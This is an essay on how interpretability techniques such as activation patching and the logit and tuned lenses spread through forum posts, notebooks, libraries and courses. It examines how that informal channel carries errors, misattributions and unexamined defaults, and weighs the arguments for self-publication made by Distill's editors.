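# How interpretability methods spread through blogs, notebooks and libraries, and what this does to their reliability

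## What interpretability researchers do and where they publish it

Interpretability research explains how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A language model learns its behaviour from text rather than from hand-written rules, and the millions or billions of numbers inside it have no labels to show why it produced one word rather than another. Since about 2020, a community of researchers in mechanistic interpretability has tried to find out what the internal parts of a network do, and to test the answers by changing those parts. Much of this community's knowledge has spread through forum posts, web articles, runnable code and courses, sometimes before a conference paper and sometimes instead of one.

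A newcomer can start with the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that combines explanation, code and the code's output on a single page. It is on the website of TransformerLens, a free library (a package of reusable code) for looking inside language models. The newcomer opens the notebook in a browser through Google Colab, a service that provides computing power. A free account is enough for this kind of work, according to StefanHex, who posted a beginners' tutorial on the forum LessWrong in the winter of 2022–23. A few lines of code load GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards. In one sitting, the newcomer can reproduce the outline of a well-known result from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with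 "Mary". Neel Nanda, who wrote both the library and the notebook, says he will "skimp on rigour" and offers the code as "easy to copy and paste" into other projects.

### What happens inside the model

The task in that sentence is indirect object identification (IOI), which means picking which of two names receives the drink. GPT-2 small first splits the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Common words are one token each, usually with the preceding space attached, so the IOI sentence is fourteen tokens long, including the comma. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and twelve layers then process these vectors in sequence.

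A layer has two parts. The first contains twelve attention heads, which move information from one token's position to a later one. The second, called an MLP, processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Any number the network computes, whether in the stream or inside a head, is called an activation.

At the last token, "to", the model converts the final state of the stream into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. For a close variant of the IOI sentence, the notebook prints logits of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". Researchers usually track the difference between the two logits because it cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as a context that makes any person's name likely to come next. The logit difference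 averages 3.55 over the notebook's eight prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name over thirty times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues got almost the same average, 3.56, from 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI, roughly 80%, probably because it requires the right name to beat every other token, while the 99.3% figure compares only the two names.

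None of this yet shows which parts of the model are responsible for its output. To find out, a researcher attaches a hook, a piece of code that reads or changes the activations at one point in the model. The crudest use of a hook is ablation, which removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, zeroing one attention head in the first layer raises the model's prediction error on a sample sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. The notebook's text refers to head 7, but its code ablates head 8. This mistake is harmless in a lesson about hooks, but it would matter a good deal in a claim about head 7.

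### Activation patching, with numbers

Ablation destroys everything a part was contributing, wanted or not. Activation patching is more selective, and it remains, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) puts it, a central experimental tool of the field. It takes a pair of sentences that differ in one respect. Here the clean sentence is the usual one, and the corrupted sentence reads "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, sets out the same procedure with landmarks and cities in place of people. There are three runs:

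1. Run the clean sentence and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted sentence and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one activation with the saved clean one, and see how far the output moves.

The measure of "how far" is a subtraction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define the patching effect for a metric M as

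*effect = M(patched) − M(corrupted)*

and, when M is the logit difference, they divide by the largest gap there was to close:

*score = [M(patched) − M(corrupted)] / [M(clean) − M(corrupted)]*

M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In this example, which uses invented numbers, M is 4.0 on the clean sentence and −3.0 on the corrupted one, where the model rightly prefers "John". Patching the residual stream at the word "to", just before the tenth layer, raises M to 2.6. The effect is 2.6 − (−3.0) = 5.6 and the full gap is 4.0 − (−3.0) = 7.0, so the score is 5.6 / 7.0 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean behaviour.

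Nanda's notebook repeats this for every layer and every position. In the early layers, only the position of the name after the comma matters, which is the one word that differs between the two sentences. Around layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), the relevant information moves to the final "to". A reader can see this at a glance on a coloured grid, which probably explains some of the method's popularity.

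What activation patching can show depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. For example, if the model needs two heads to answer "Mary", restoring only one of them has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. A sweep in one direction can therefore miss parts that a sweep in the other would find. Even when researchers run both directions, patching one place at a time leaves some joint effects of several places undetectable, according to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*.

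### Circuits and features

Researchers combine such experiments to identify a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections said to carry out a particular task. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour on that task. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the final position, where it steers a last group, the name movers, away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output. When the team ablated the name movers, other heads that had been idle took over their role. An ablation can thus make an important part look dispensable. Nanda's quick version recovered the three main groups of heads but at first missed these backups.

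Attention heads are built into the model's architecture, but meaning does not divide neatly among its components, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. On the IOI sentence, they might hope to find a feature that is active whenever a name has already appeared. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary and factions, describes how promising results from the AI company Anthropic in 2023 led to a flurry of follow-up work on these autoencoders.

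### Five forms of the informal channel

A conference paper can report all of the above, but it tends to leave out how to do the work in practice. Most of that knowledge spreads through forum posts, interactive articles, notebooks, libraries and courses, which together can be called the informal channel. None of them needs approval from a journal or conference to reach readers.

Forum posts are a good place for researchers to explain their choices, even when the reasons are embarrassing. In *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, a LessWrong companion to their paper, the IOI team admits to "streetlight interpretability", meaning that they picked IOI largely because it looked easy to interpret. They expect it to be unrepresentative of what models do. They also describe a mistake in their first ablations, which replaced a head's output with its average over IOI sentences.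 That average still carried the fact that some name was duplicated, so the heads that detect duplication seemed hardly to matter. The paper explains the corrected procedure in a few lines, but a beginner can learn from the post how the mistake looked to the researchers who made it. StefanHex's tutorial similarly passes on working habits, including which experiment to try first on a new behaviour, which plots to draw, and a personal distrust of ablation because it "can mess up your model".

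Some interpretability researchers publish their work as interactive web articles. The web journal Distill, which ran from 2016 to 2021, published diagrams that respond to the reader's cursor. Its article *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* complains that researchers had to write "proxy papers" for such work to get academic credit. Anthropic's series of web articles, the Transformer Circuits Thread, includes exercises in which readers write the weights of an attention head by hand, which conference proceedings don't typically offer.

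People who copy code from a notebook also copy the many small decisions built into it. Nanda's IOI notebook uses eight prompts of equal token length and swaps the names so that the model's general preference for "John" cancels out. His two demonstration notebooks contain nearly the same plotting function, with the same red-and-blue colour scale centred on zero, so anyone who pastes the code gets plots in the same style. Readers also improve the code. A commenter on StefanHex's tutorial offered a rewritten notebook that no longer crashed when Colab ran out of memory.

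Researchers who use a library also adopt its settings, especially the defaults, which apply unless they choose otherwise. Before version 3.0, TransformerLens by default adjusted a model's weights on loading, in ways meant to simplify the internals without changing the output. Since April 2026, its new loading method has left the weights unchanged unless the user requests the adjustment (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Researchers who never chose the setting themselves have little reason to mention it in a methods section.

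Courses determine what newcomers learn first and what they may never learn. The best known is ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research whose exercises include the IOI circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda send readers there for the basics of patching, and to a glossary on Nanda's website. In *How ARENA Course Material Gets Made*, one of the course's main writers lists active research as a criterion for choosing topics, and says he left out causal tracing, an influential older relative of today's patching methods, because it didn't meet that criterion.

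All five forms also spread a choice of model and task, and they reinforce one another in this. TransformerLens' *Tutorials* page points beginners to the main demo and then to the IOI notebook. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, lists IOI among the few well-understood circuits. Four years after the original work, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* still used GPT-2 small and IOI, partly because the answer is one easily scored token and partly because it could compare its results with existing literature. These reasons are sensible for each researcher, but together they concentrate the field's experience on one small model and one sentence pattern. Language models have learned the example too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 lists the circuit's heads, refers to TransformerLens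 tutorials, and wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

### Informal does not mean unreviewed

The format of interpretability research doesn't reliably show whether it was peer reviewed. Distill was a peer-reviewed journal, but its articles looked very different from usual journal articles, and even Saphra and Wiegreffe call its *Circuits* series "blogposts". A preprint on the server arXiv looks like a finished paper but may not have been reviewed.

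The same piece of work can also change status. The IOI study, *Interpretability in the Wild*, appeared as a preprint and as a forum post, and Nanda went through it with three of its authors in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. It then passed review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023. The number of heads is 26 in the preprint but 28 in the abstract in a listing of the conference version. To judge how far to trust a result, it helps to know who checked it and which version they checked, and the web address does not establish either. There was little formal review in the early years, however. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most work from the mechanistic community circulated on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and seldom reached even arXiv.

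Researchers disagree about the drawbacks of this habit. Its defenders say that a student with a browser can use the kind of tools Nanda missed when he left Anthropic, and that a method can reach its users within days. Critics reply that people who copy code also copy its errors, along with settings they haven't examined. Both attitudes appear in the comments on the IOI team's own post. One commenter, who had helped answer the paper's reviewers, credits one of them with catching an incorrect definition of the task. Another guesses that the paper is harder to read than it should be because it had to conform to peer review.

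## How methods spread from blog posts into common use

Interpretability researchers were sharing runnable code well before the mechanistic community formed. In the summer of 2015, Google engineers released DeepDream, a notebook that alters a photograph to strengthen whatever patterns an image-recognition network detects in it. Many people used it to turn clouds into dogs, but it also let outsiders look inside a network without writing the code themselves. Researchers who studied language took a more conventional route, through workshops and conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused analyses by these researchers to 2016. The timeline in their slides shows a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, by November 2018 and a track at a major language-processing conference by July 2020.

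### From Distill to the forums

Researchers who studied image models could publish in Distill, which formally launched in March 2017 and stopped accepting submissions in 2021, when its volunteer editors were worn out. From March 2020 to April 2021, a team at OpenAI published the *Circuits* thread there, a series on how neurons in a vision network combine simple detectors, such as curve detectors, into more complex ones. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classification and which researchers were beginning to distrust.

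Members of the team then moved to Anthropic, where they started the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021 and switched from studying image models to language models. In March 2022 they published a report on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. They kept Distill's interactive format and continued to publish long investigations in instalments. Because Anthropic publishes the thread itself, the articles don't go through outside peer review as Distill's did.

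The study of circuits broke with earlier work in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language it continued what others were already doing, though the two groups had little contact. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, often because they worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. They talked on LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum, and Discord and Slack servers. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the end of this period to mid-2023, based on informed judgement rather than a count of posts against papers.

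Mechanistic interpretability researchers published on blogs and forums partly for convenience and partly on principle. Some members of the community argued against formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities, while others wanted more contact with academics. Mechanistic researchers may have assumed that language researchers stayed off the forums because they weren't interested, but many language researchers didn't know that the forums were discussing their subject.

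### Shared code and the turn to conferences

In 2022 Nanda released a library called EasyTransformer, which he later renamed TransformerLens. He had left Anthropic's interpretability team to work independently and was, he recalls on the TransformerLens code page, "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He also says that the library's core features closely follow Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool that the company had described in a web article in 2021. Outsiders could thus use a free imitation of Garcon's interface on small public models.

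The change of name broke some existing programs, and TransformerLens' *Getting Started* page still has instructions for installing the old version for code that depends on it. By June 2026 the library could load more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. The two key tutorials listed on its code page are Nanda's main demonstration notebook and ARENA's introduction to interpretability, whose exercises Callum McDougall wrote for TransformerLens. The page therefore directs new users to a course that also introduces other students to the library.

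The community began to appear at academic conferences in 2023, with papers at ICLR including the IOI study. It held its first workshop in 2024 at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Its members preferred these general conferences to the specialised ones where language researchers had presented similar work for years. The language conferences restricted preprints, which deterred some members, but the organisers have since dropped the rule. Researchers also continued to use the older channels, and Anthropic still publishes major results on its own site.

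### The logit lens in 2020

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2 that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published on LessWrong in August 2020, with a Colab notebook for trying the method. A language model normally turns only the last state of its residual stream into logits. When nostalgebraist applied that final step to the earlier states, the results often made sense.

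The algebra is short. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, slightly simplified here, hₗ is the residual stream at layer l, and W is the matrix that converts the stream into one score per token. LayerNorm is a step that brings a vector to a standard size and then multiplies each of its entries by a learned weight. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the model's real output is

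*logits = LayerNorm[ hₗ + everything the later layers add ] · W*

and the logit lens sets the later additions to zero:

*logit lens = LayerNorm[ hₗ ] · W*

It gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer l. It requires no training and takes a few lines of code.

nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer guesses "oreceptor", and later layers settle on the correct "oregressive". Early layers tended to produce nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and the final answer was often among the top candidates by the middle of the network. The intermediate states almost never looked like the input, which surprised the author.

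nostalgebraist also set out the method's limits in the post, calling it a lens because it shows "some of what is going on, not all of it", and explaining why it might not work at all on another model. If each layer rotated its vectors before doing anything else, the model could still perform exactly the same computation, but the intermediate vectors would be in the wrong coordinates for W and the lens would return garbage. GPT-2 probably avoids this problem by keeping roughly the same coordinates throughout, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

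The idea had a close precedent. In January 2020, Kao, Wu and colleagues, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, had applied the output layer of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, to each of its hidden layers. They recovered the input sentence, whereas nostalgebraist recovered guesses about the next word. This is roughly what one would expect, since BERT's output layer predicts the word at its own position and GPT-2's predicts the following one. A commenter on the LessWrong post called the BERT paper "essentially the same technique as the logit lens" and asked people to cite both. The request had little visible effect. Belrose and colleagues and later software papers credit the post with introducing the lens.

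The forum lists more than seventy later posts and comments that link to the post, which gives a rough measure of how far it spread within that community. The first is from September 2020 and the most recent from July 2026. One reader guessed that it was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature and asked whether anyone had statistics, but nobody in the thread offered any.

### Four versions under one name

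People who taught and packaged the lens kept its central idea, which is to decode early, but they changed the arithmetic. The original post, the tuned lens paper, Nanda's IOI notebook for TransformerLens and a Northeastern University course taught by the Bau Lab all describe a logit lens, and no two of them compute quite the same thing:

- nostalgebraist used vectors that LayerNorm had brought to standard size, but from before the learned weights.
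- Belrose and colleagues apply the whole of LayerNorm and then W.
- Nanda divides by the size that the vector has at the end of the network, not at the layer he is inspecting, and then looks only at the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
- The formula in the first week of the Bau Lab course multiplies the raw vector by W with no LayerNorm at all.

Nanda divides everything by the same number for a good reason. The layers' contributions then add up exactly to the total, and his next plot relies on that. His version is also adequate for the exercise. It shows that, on his eight prompts, GPT-2 small does not distinguish the two names until layer 7, gains almost all of its preference for the right one from the attention heads of layer 9, and loses a little afterwards.

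The differences between versions of the logit lens affect some conclusions but not others. Dividing a vector by a positive number cannot change which of two names has the higher score, so versions that differ only in this division show "Mary" overtaking "John" at the same layer. They give different values for the size of the lead and for every probability. Leaving out the learned weights can also change the order of the tokens. A reader who compares "the model is 60% sure by layer 20" across two studies therefore needs to know which version each study used, which the name "logit lens" doesn't specify.

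Nanda's notebook also leaves out the condition about shared coordinates. It introduces the lens as a simulation of deleting all the later layers, then moves on to the plot. The omission does no harm for GPT-2 small, since the simple version works reasonably well on GPT-2 models, as Belrose and colleagues agree. But Nanda wrote the code for people to reuse on other models, and the notebook doesn't warn that the lens may fail on them.

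### What the tuned lens corrected

nostalgebraist was apparently the first to see the method fail. In May 2021 the author added a note to the post with a link to a second notebook, which tried the lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. These included GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. Belrose and colleagues credit this notebook with the discovery that the lens extracts nothing useful from GPT-Neo. The note in the post puts it more cheerfully: a variant of the decoder "dramatically helps with interpreting some models". Anyone who read only the post could easily have missed that the original decoder fails on those models. The variant keeps the network's last layer in place and skips only the ones between, and it was only a partial success.

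The full correction came in March 2023, almost two years later. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens also struggled with BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and with the smallest model in Meta's OPT family. In more than half of the layers of both models, the lens's top prediction was often the most recent input token. Someone who took this at face value might conclude that those layers were predicting a repeat of that token.

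They also measured a subtler fault, bias, by averaging the lens's predictions over a large body of text and comparing the result with the same average for the model's real output. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave the tokens the model favours 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average. By comparison, the smallest and largest Pythia models they used, which differ in size by a factor of 75, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The bias matters because people tend to read the successive predictions as the model revising its answer in light of evidence. If the lens pushes the same tokens down at every early layer regardless of the text, part of the apparent change is an artefact of the lens.

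Belrose and colleagues give two causes. The first is the zero in the formula. Later layers may add some constant amount on every input, and a lens that assumes they add nothing will be wrong by that amount. The second is the one nostalgebraist had imagined: layers really do represent things in somewhat different coordinates, and the mismatch grows with the distance between them. A few entries with extremely large values, unevenly spread over the layers, make this worse. The tuned lens has one learned correction for each problem:

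*tuned lens = logit lens( Aₗ · hₗ + bₗ )*

The vector bₗ approximates what the later layers usually add, and the matrix Aₗ converts layer l's coordinates to those of the last layer. Training adjusts both so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the trained lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth and had much less bias.

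The correction makes the method less simple, because somebody must train a separate matrix for every layer of every model, although one trained on Meta's LLaMA carried over well to Vicuna, a chat model built from it. A trained lens might also learn to use information in the stream that the model doesn't use. To test this, the team found the directions in the stream on which the lens depended most and erased them from the model. The directions that were important to the lens tended to be important to the model too. This is decent evidence that the tuned lens relies on information the model uses. It doesn't show that the model treats its intermediate states as predictions, although the plots make it easy to read them that way. Saphra and Wiegreffe note a similar criticism of the logit lens, that it gives a very incomplete account of what causes the output.

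### What libraries offer now

Current software still includes the original logit lens. The Tuned Lens package has both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and its tutorial plots their results on GPT-2 one above the other. It also includes an instruction for TransformerLens users to switch off a default adjustment that would otherwise clash with the lens. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a newer library whose three built-in methods include the logit lens, cited to the August 2020 post, but not the tuned lens.

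nnterp's purpose is to make the same code run on many kinds of model, and two of the families on its list are BLOOM and OPT. A user can therefore apply the logit lens with one command to families in which Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable. On loading a model, the library checks that its internal arrays have the expected shapes and that interventions change the output. These are useful checks. They would all pass on a model for which the lens prints nonsense, because the code would be working exactly as written.

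By early 2024, beginners could find the tuned lens, an improved version of the logit lens, but only if they opened the right notebook. *Useful starting code for interpretability*, a LessWrong list of notebooks from February 2024, includes one for the tuned lens and calls it the "successor" to the logit lens. But the list also highly recommends Nanda's notebook, which covers only the logit lens, and it advises readers to copy a notebook and start tweaking it.

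In 2026 a third lens began to spread along much the same route. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published on Anthropic's own site, present the Jacobian lens as a refinement of the logit lens. They nudge the stream at layer l slightly, calculate how the last layer's state responds at the same position and at later ones, and average this response over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix Jₗ, which they use to translate the early state before decoding it:

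*Jacobian lens = softmax( W · norm( Jₗ · hₗ ) )*

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. If Jₗ changed nothing, the formula would be the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens's matrix to imitate the model's next prediction, while Gurnee and colleagues calculate Jₗ from the model's own sensitivity, including effects on words it may produce later. Gurnee and colleagues report that the new lens gives meaningful readings at depths where the logit lens does not, though roughly the first third of the network remains mostly unreadable.

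Neuronpedia soon hosted an interactive explainer, *Jacobian lens*, with readings from open models. At Anthropic's request, an outside researcher wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, accepting the main claims and predicting that the lens would be useful but limited in practice. A later LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reported that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, losing the remaining layer by a single rank. This is weak evidence about much larger models, because the logit lens was invented for the GPT-2 family and has always done best on it. It is much stronger evidence for anyone planning to use the Jacobian lens in a GPT-2 notebook.

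### Activation patching loses its first authors

Activation patching spread in the other direction, from academic papers to the forums. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in GPT-2. They changed a word such as "nurse" to "man" in a short sentence and recorded the model's internal values. Then they ran the original sentence with one neuron or attention head set to the value it had taken for "man". The resulting shift in probability between "she" and "he" measured how much of the bias passed through that part. They took the framework from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediary. In the same year, Atticus Geiger and colleagues studied a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. They swapped internal vectors between pairs of inputs to test whether the network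 computes a particular intermediate step.

The method became widely known in the mechanistic interpretability community through a 2022 paper on ROME, a technique for editing facts stored in a language model. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a procedure they called causal tracing to find where GPT models store a fact such as the city in which a landmark stands. It kept the central operation of patching but changed how the input was corrupted. They added random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name instead of using a second meaningful sentence. Researchers therefore don't have to write a matching sentence for every prompt, but, as Nanda points out in the IOI notebook for TransformerLens, the noise may break the model in ways unrelated to the question. Meng and colleagues cited Vig and colleagues for the general approach.

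That credit is missing from Nanda's popular 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which he hoped would become a "canonical source" for the field's concepts. In their history, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that he attributed activation patching to the ROME paper, whereas they name the two groups from 2020 as the first. They also note that he counted the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper he credited for it.

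Nanda repeated the attribution in the IOI notebook, where he writes that patching was "first introduced in David Bau and Kevin Meng's excellent ROME paper". The sentence was still on the library's website in January 2026, more than a year after Saphra and Wiegreffe published the correction. Wrong credit is easy to leave uncorrected because it doesn't stop the code from working.

A student who follows the link to ROME can trace the method back to Vig and colleagues through its references, but a student who stops at the notebook learns how to do patching without the theory behind it. The notebook's version of patching doesn't separate a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other components, which is what mediation analysis was designed to do. Nanda warns that the technique shows which components belong to a circuit but not how they connect.

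Wang and colleagues needed this distinction for the IOI circuit, where a head can matter because it writes to the output or because it changes what a later head attends to. They separated the two effects with path patching, a refinement that copies an activation along chosen connections only. They also went back to using pairs of meaningful sentences instead of noise. The community's best-known result therefore used the technical ideas of the 2020 work, even while the community's teaching materials credited someone else.

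### The IOI circuit as an exercise

Nanda then turned this study into a lesson in a notebook, keeping the task, the model and the logit difference as the measure. He replaced path patching with two simpler steps. He first calculated how much each head directly added to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", then patched heads one at a time, at all positions in the sentence at once. His prompts came in mirrored pairs, with each prompt serving as the corrupted version of its partner. The average logit differences for the clean and corrupted prompts were therefore equal and opposite, which gave the patching score a simple scale.

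The short version recovers the circuit's main groups of heads and one of the paper's surprising findings. Two heads in layer 9 push strongly towards the right name, while one in layer 10 and one in layer 11 push against it. Nanda also notes that the latest version of the paper adds one head to the circuit and removes another, a correction that a printed tutorial could not have kept up with. Informal editing also lets errors through. In one passage he names head 0 of layer 5 as an induction head, but his earlier results and the code below the passage both point to head 5.

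More importantly, the lesson leaves out the uncertainty in the research it imitates. Wang and colleagues had to decide which of many plausible experiments to believe, and were misled at least once, while in Nanda's notebook each experiment leads to the next and agrees with the last. Before the analysis, Nanda invites readers to guess how the model might solve the task, and rightly admits that he is "cheating somewhat, since I know the answer".

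ARENA's exercise goes further than the notebook. The TransformerLens code page describes it as a replication of the paper and lists path patching, which the notebook leaves out, among the techniques it covers. The exercise comes with full solutions and, in Nanda's words, is "full of snippets to copy". The Bau Lab also teaches the circuit, in a university course that covers the three criteria Wang and colleagues used to judge their own explanation. Nanda introduced his video walkthrough of the paper by calling this perhaps the third well-understood circuit in any real model, and having so few to choose from helps explain why these teaching materials all used the same one.

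The number of people who have learned the method this way is unknown. There seems to be no published count of those who have run the library's notebook or finished the course's exercise. The download badge on the library's code page counts installations of the whole package, including those by automated systems, rather than people who worked through a tutorial. Counting citations of the IOI paper would also leave these people out, because a student who pastes the patching code into a project on another task has no particular reason to cite the paper.

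## The case for articles, notebooks and shared libraries

Before there was a mechanistic interpretability community, Chris Olah was arguing that researchers undervalue explanation. By March 2017 his blog on neural networks had more than two million reads, but he worried that explaining other people's discoveries was a lesser job than making them. In his farewell post (2017), he says that the idea of "research debt" was his response to these insecurities, though the argument is better than that origin might suggest.

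### Research debt

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) borrow the idea of debt from programmers, who speak of technical debt when they save time now with code that will cause trouble later. Researchers build up a similar debt when they publish results without making them easy to understand. LessWrong's *Distillation and Pedagogy* quotes the four forms Olah and Carter list: poor explanations, unpolished ideas, noise (more papers than anyone can filter), and bad notation that survives because it came first. For example, physicists still call an object with extra electrons negative.

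The core of the argument is arithmetic. An author pays the cost of explaining once, while every reader pays the cost of understanding. In a group of N researchers who all want to follow one another's work, each one spends roughly

*effort per researcher = a + bN*

where a is the effort of explaining one's own work and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. Spending more on a lowers b. As the group grows, the second term dominates, and eventually people cope by specialising and stop following most of the field.

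Olah's average post had over 100,000 readers, and most of his articles took him 50 to 200 hours to write. With 100,000 readers, a 200-hour article saves as much time as it took to write if each reader saves 7.2 seconds. With twenty readers, each would have to save ten hours. The case for spending this long on an article is therefore strong for a good explanation of activation patching, which most newcomers to the field need to learn, and much weaker for an ordinary paper with a few specialist readers.

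In Olah and Carter's experience, many researchers would like to explain things well but have no career path, few role models and little credit for doing so. They think this, more than a wish to make results look difficult, is why so few do this work. Researchers also can't leave it to a junior writer, because refining an idea can take as much understanding as discovering it. Nanda took up the argument directly in mechanistic interpretability, where he gives resolving "some research debt" as the goal of his glossary, since the field's terms were scattered across papers that weren't written as introductions.

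Olah and Carter say that a good explanation often transforms the idea. Readers then learn the transformed version, which may not have been tested. Nanda's IOI notebook, which leaves out the original paper's doubts, is one example. Olah and Carter are probably right that people who can't explain an idea often don't understand it, but a clear explanation can also be wrong.

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill*, along with prizes and free tools, so that explanations would count as "real academic contributions". Four years later, the editors no longer believed that a journal would achieve this. They found that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were unmoved by the journal. They had also come to think that authors lacked time and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills more than they lacked a venue.

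### Publishing without a journal

Distill's editors concluded in their closing editorial (2021) that authors should self-publish most papers, on one-off websites or on a future server for interactive articles. They still saw a role for a few central, journal-like bodies. Self-publishing lets authors move fast, choose any format and work outside the scope of existing journals.

They also make an argument about incentives. In formal review, authors have the most at stake and the least control, while editors and overworked reviewers gain nothing from speed. When authors ask colleagues for comments instead, the authors run the process and can keep it moving. Their colleagues can concentrate on improving the work because they don't have to accept or reject it. The editors say that this informal review is often faster and gives more relevant feedback.

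Distill's editors also noticed that reviewers' effort varied enormously. From discussion articles, such as the community discussion Distill published of a much-debated paper, they learned that people will spend "orders of magnitude more energy" on a review when they think it matters and expect others to treat it as a scientific contribution. The editors would therefore concentrate review on important and controversial papers. This is sensible for a paper that is controversial when it appears, but works less well for a method whose importance grows slowly. Belrose and colleagues' systematic account of the logit lens's failures, for example, came more than two and a half years after the original post.

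The editors concede that peer review has many benefits. It can keep out misinformation and irreproducible results, and it can spare readers papers that aren't worth their time. Junior researchers may get feedback that they couldn't get elsewhere, and competing groups have to engage with each other's criticisms. Anonymous reviewing may also be fairer. The editors doubt that journals are the best way to achieve all this, but they mostly write "we suspect", and they rely on their own experience rather than a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed work.

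They describe informal review as help for "someone they know", and its weakness is that it depends on such contacts. An author at a large laboratory can ask colleagues, but a student who knows nobody in the field may get no review at all, even though the informal channel is supposed to help such students most.

The strain on Distill's volunteer editors is another reason for caution. On top of their regular jobs, they spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams and writing of some early articles, an effort they compare to writing a short article of their own. They also mentored authors and then had to decide whether to accept their articles. Some authors offered them co-authorship, which would have compromised their independence. Eventually several volunteers burned out, and review became nearly as slow as at a typical journal.

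Distill's quality thus depended on a few highly skilled volunteers, and self-publication doesn't provide more of them. Anyone can use the free Distill template, but it doesn't include 50 hours of editing. The editors' best reply is that mentoring works better outside a journal, because it can start early in a project and the mentor can become a co-author. That seems right, but it helps only authors who find a mentor.

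Some critics doubted that Distill was independent. Kent Anderson, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), reported that 21 of its first 26 authors worked for Google and that 12 of the 26 had been editors. The second figure is still high, but it seems to count bylines, since the 12 are three people's names repeated, and one of the three became an editor only after publishing his article. Anderson argued that publishing "requires independence from the source", which volunteers from one company could not easily provide. He also noted that nobody had announced a winner of Distill's prize, for which the organisers had raised $125,000.

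The editors replied in 2021 that their own articles benefited readers, and that a structure that made them look corrupt was probably a bad one. Self-publication removes the appearance of corruption because it doesn't imply that an independent person has approved the work. Readers then have to address Anderson's objection themselves, by looking for an independent check.

### A shorter gap between idea and result

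One argument for shared tools is that they speed up research before there is anything to publish. In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) borrow the phrase "time to first plot" from users of the Julia programming language, who use it for the wait before a first plot appears. People who train large models seldom think about this delay because training takes so long anyway, but researchers exploring a finished model face it with every new question. Anthropic therefore kept commonly used models loaded on a server that researchers could connect to from a notebook.

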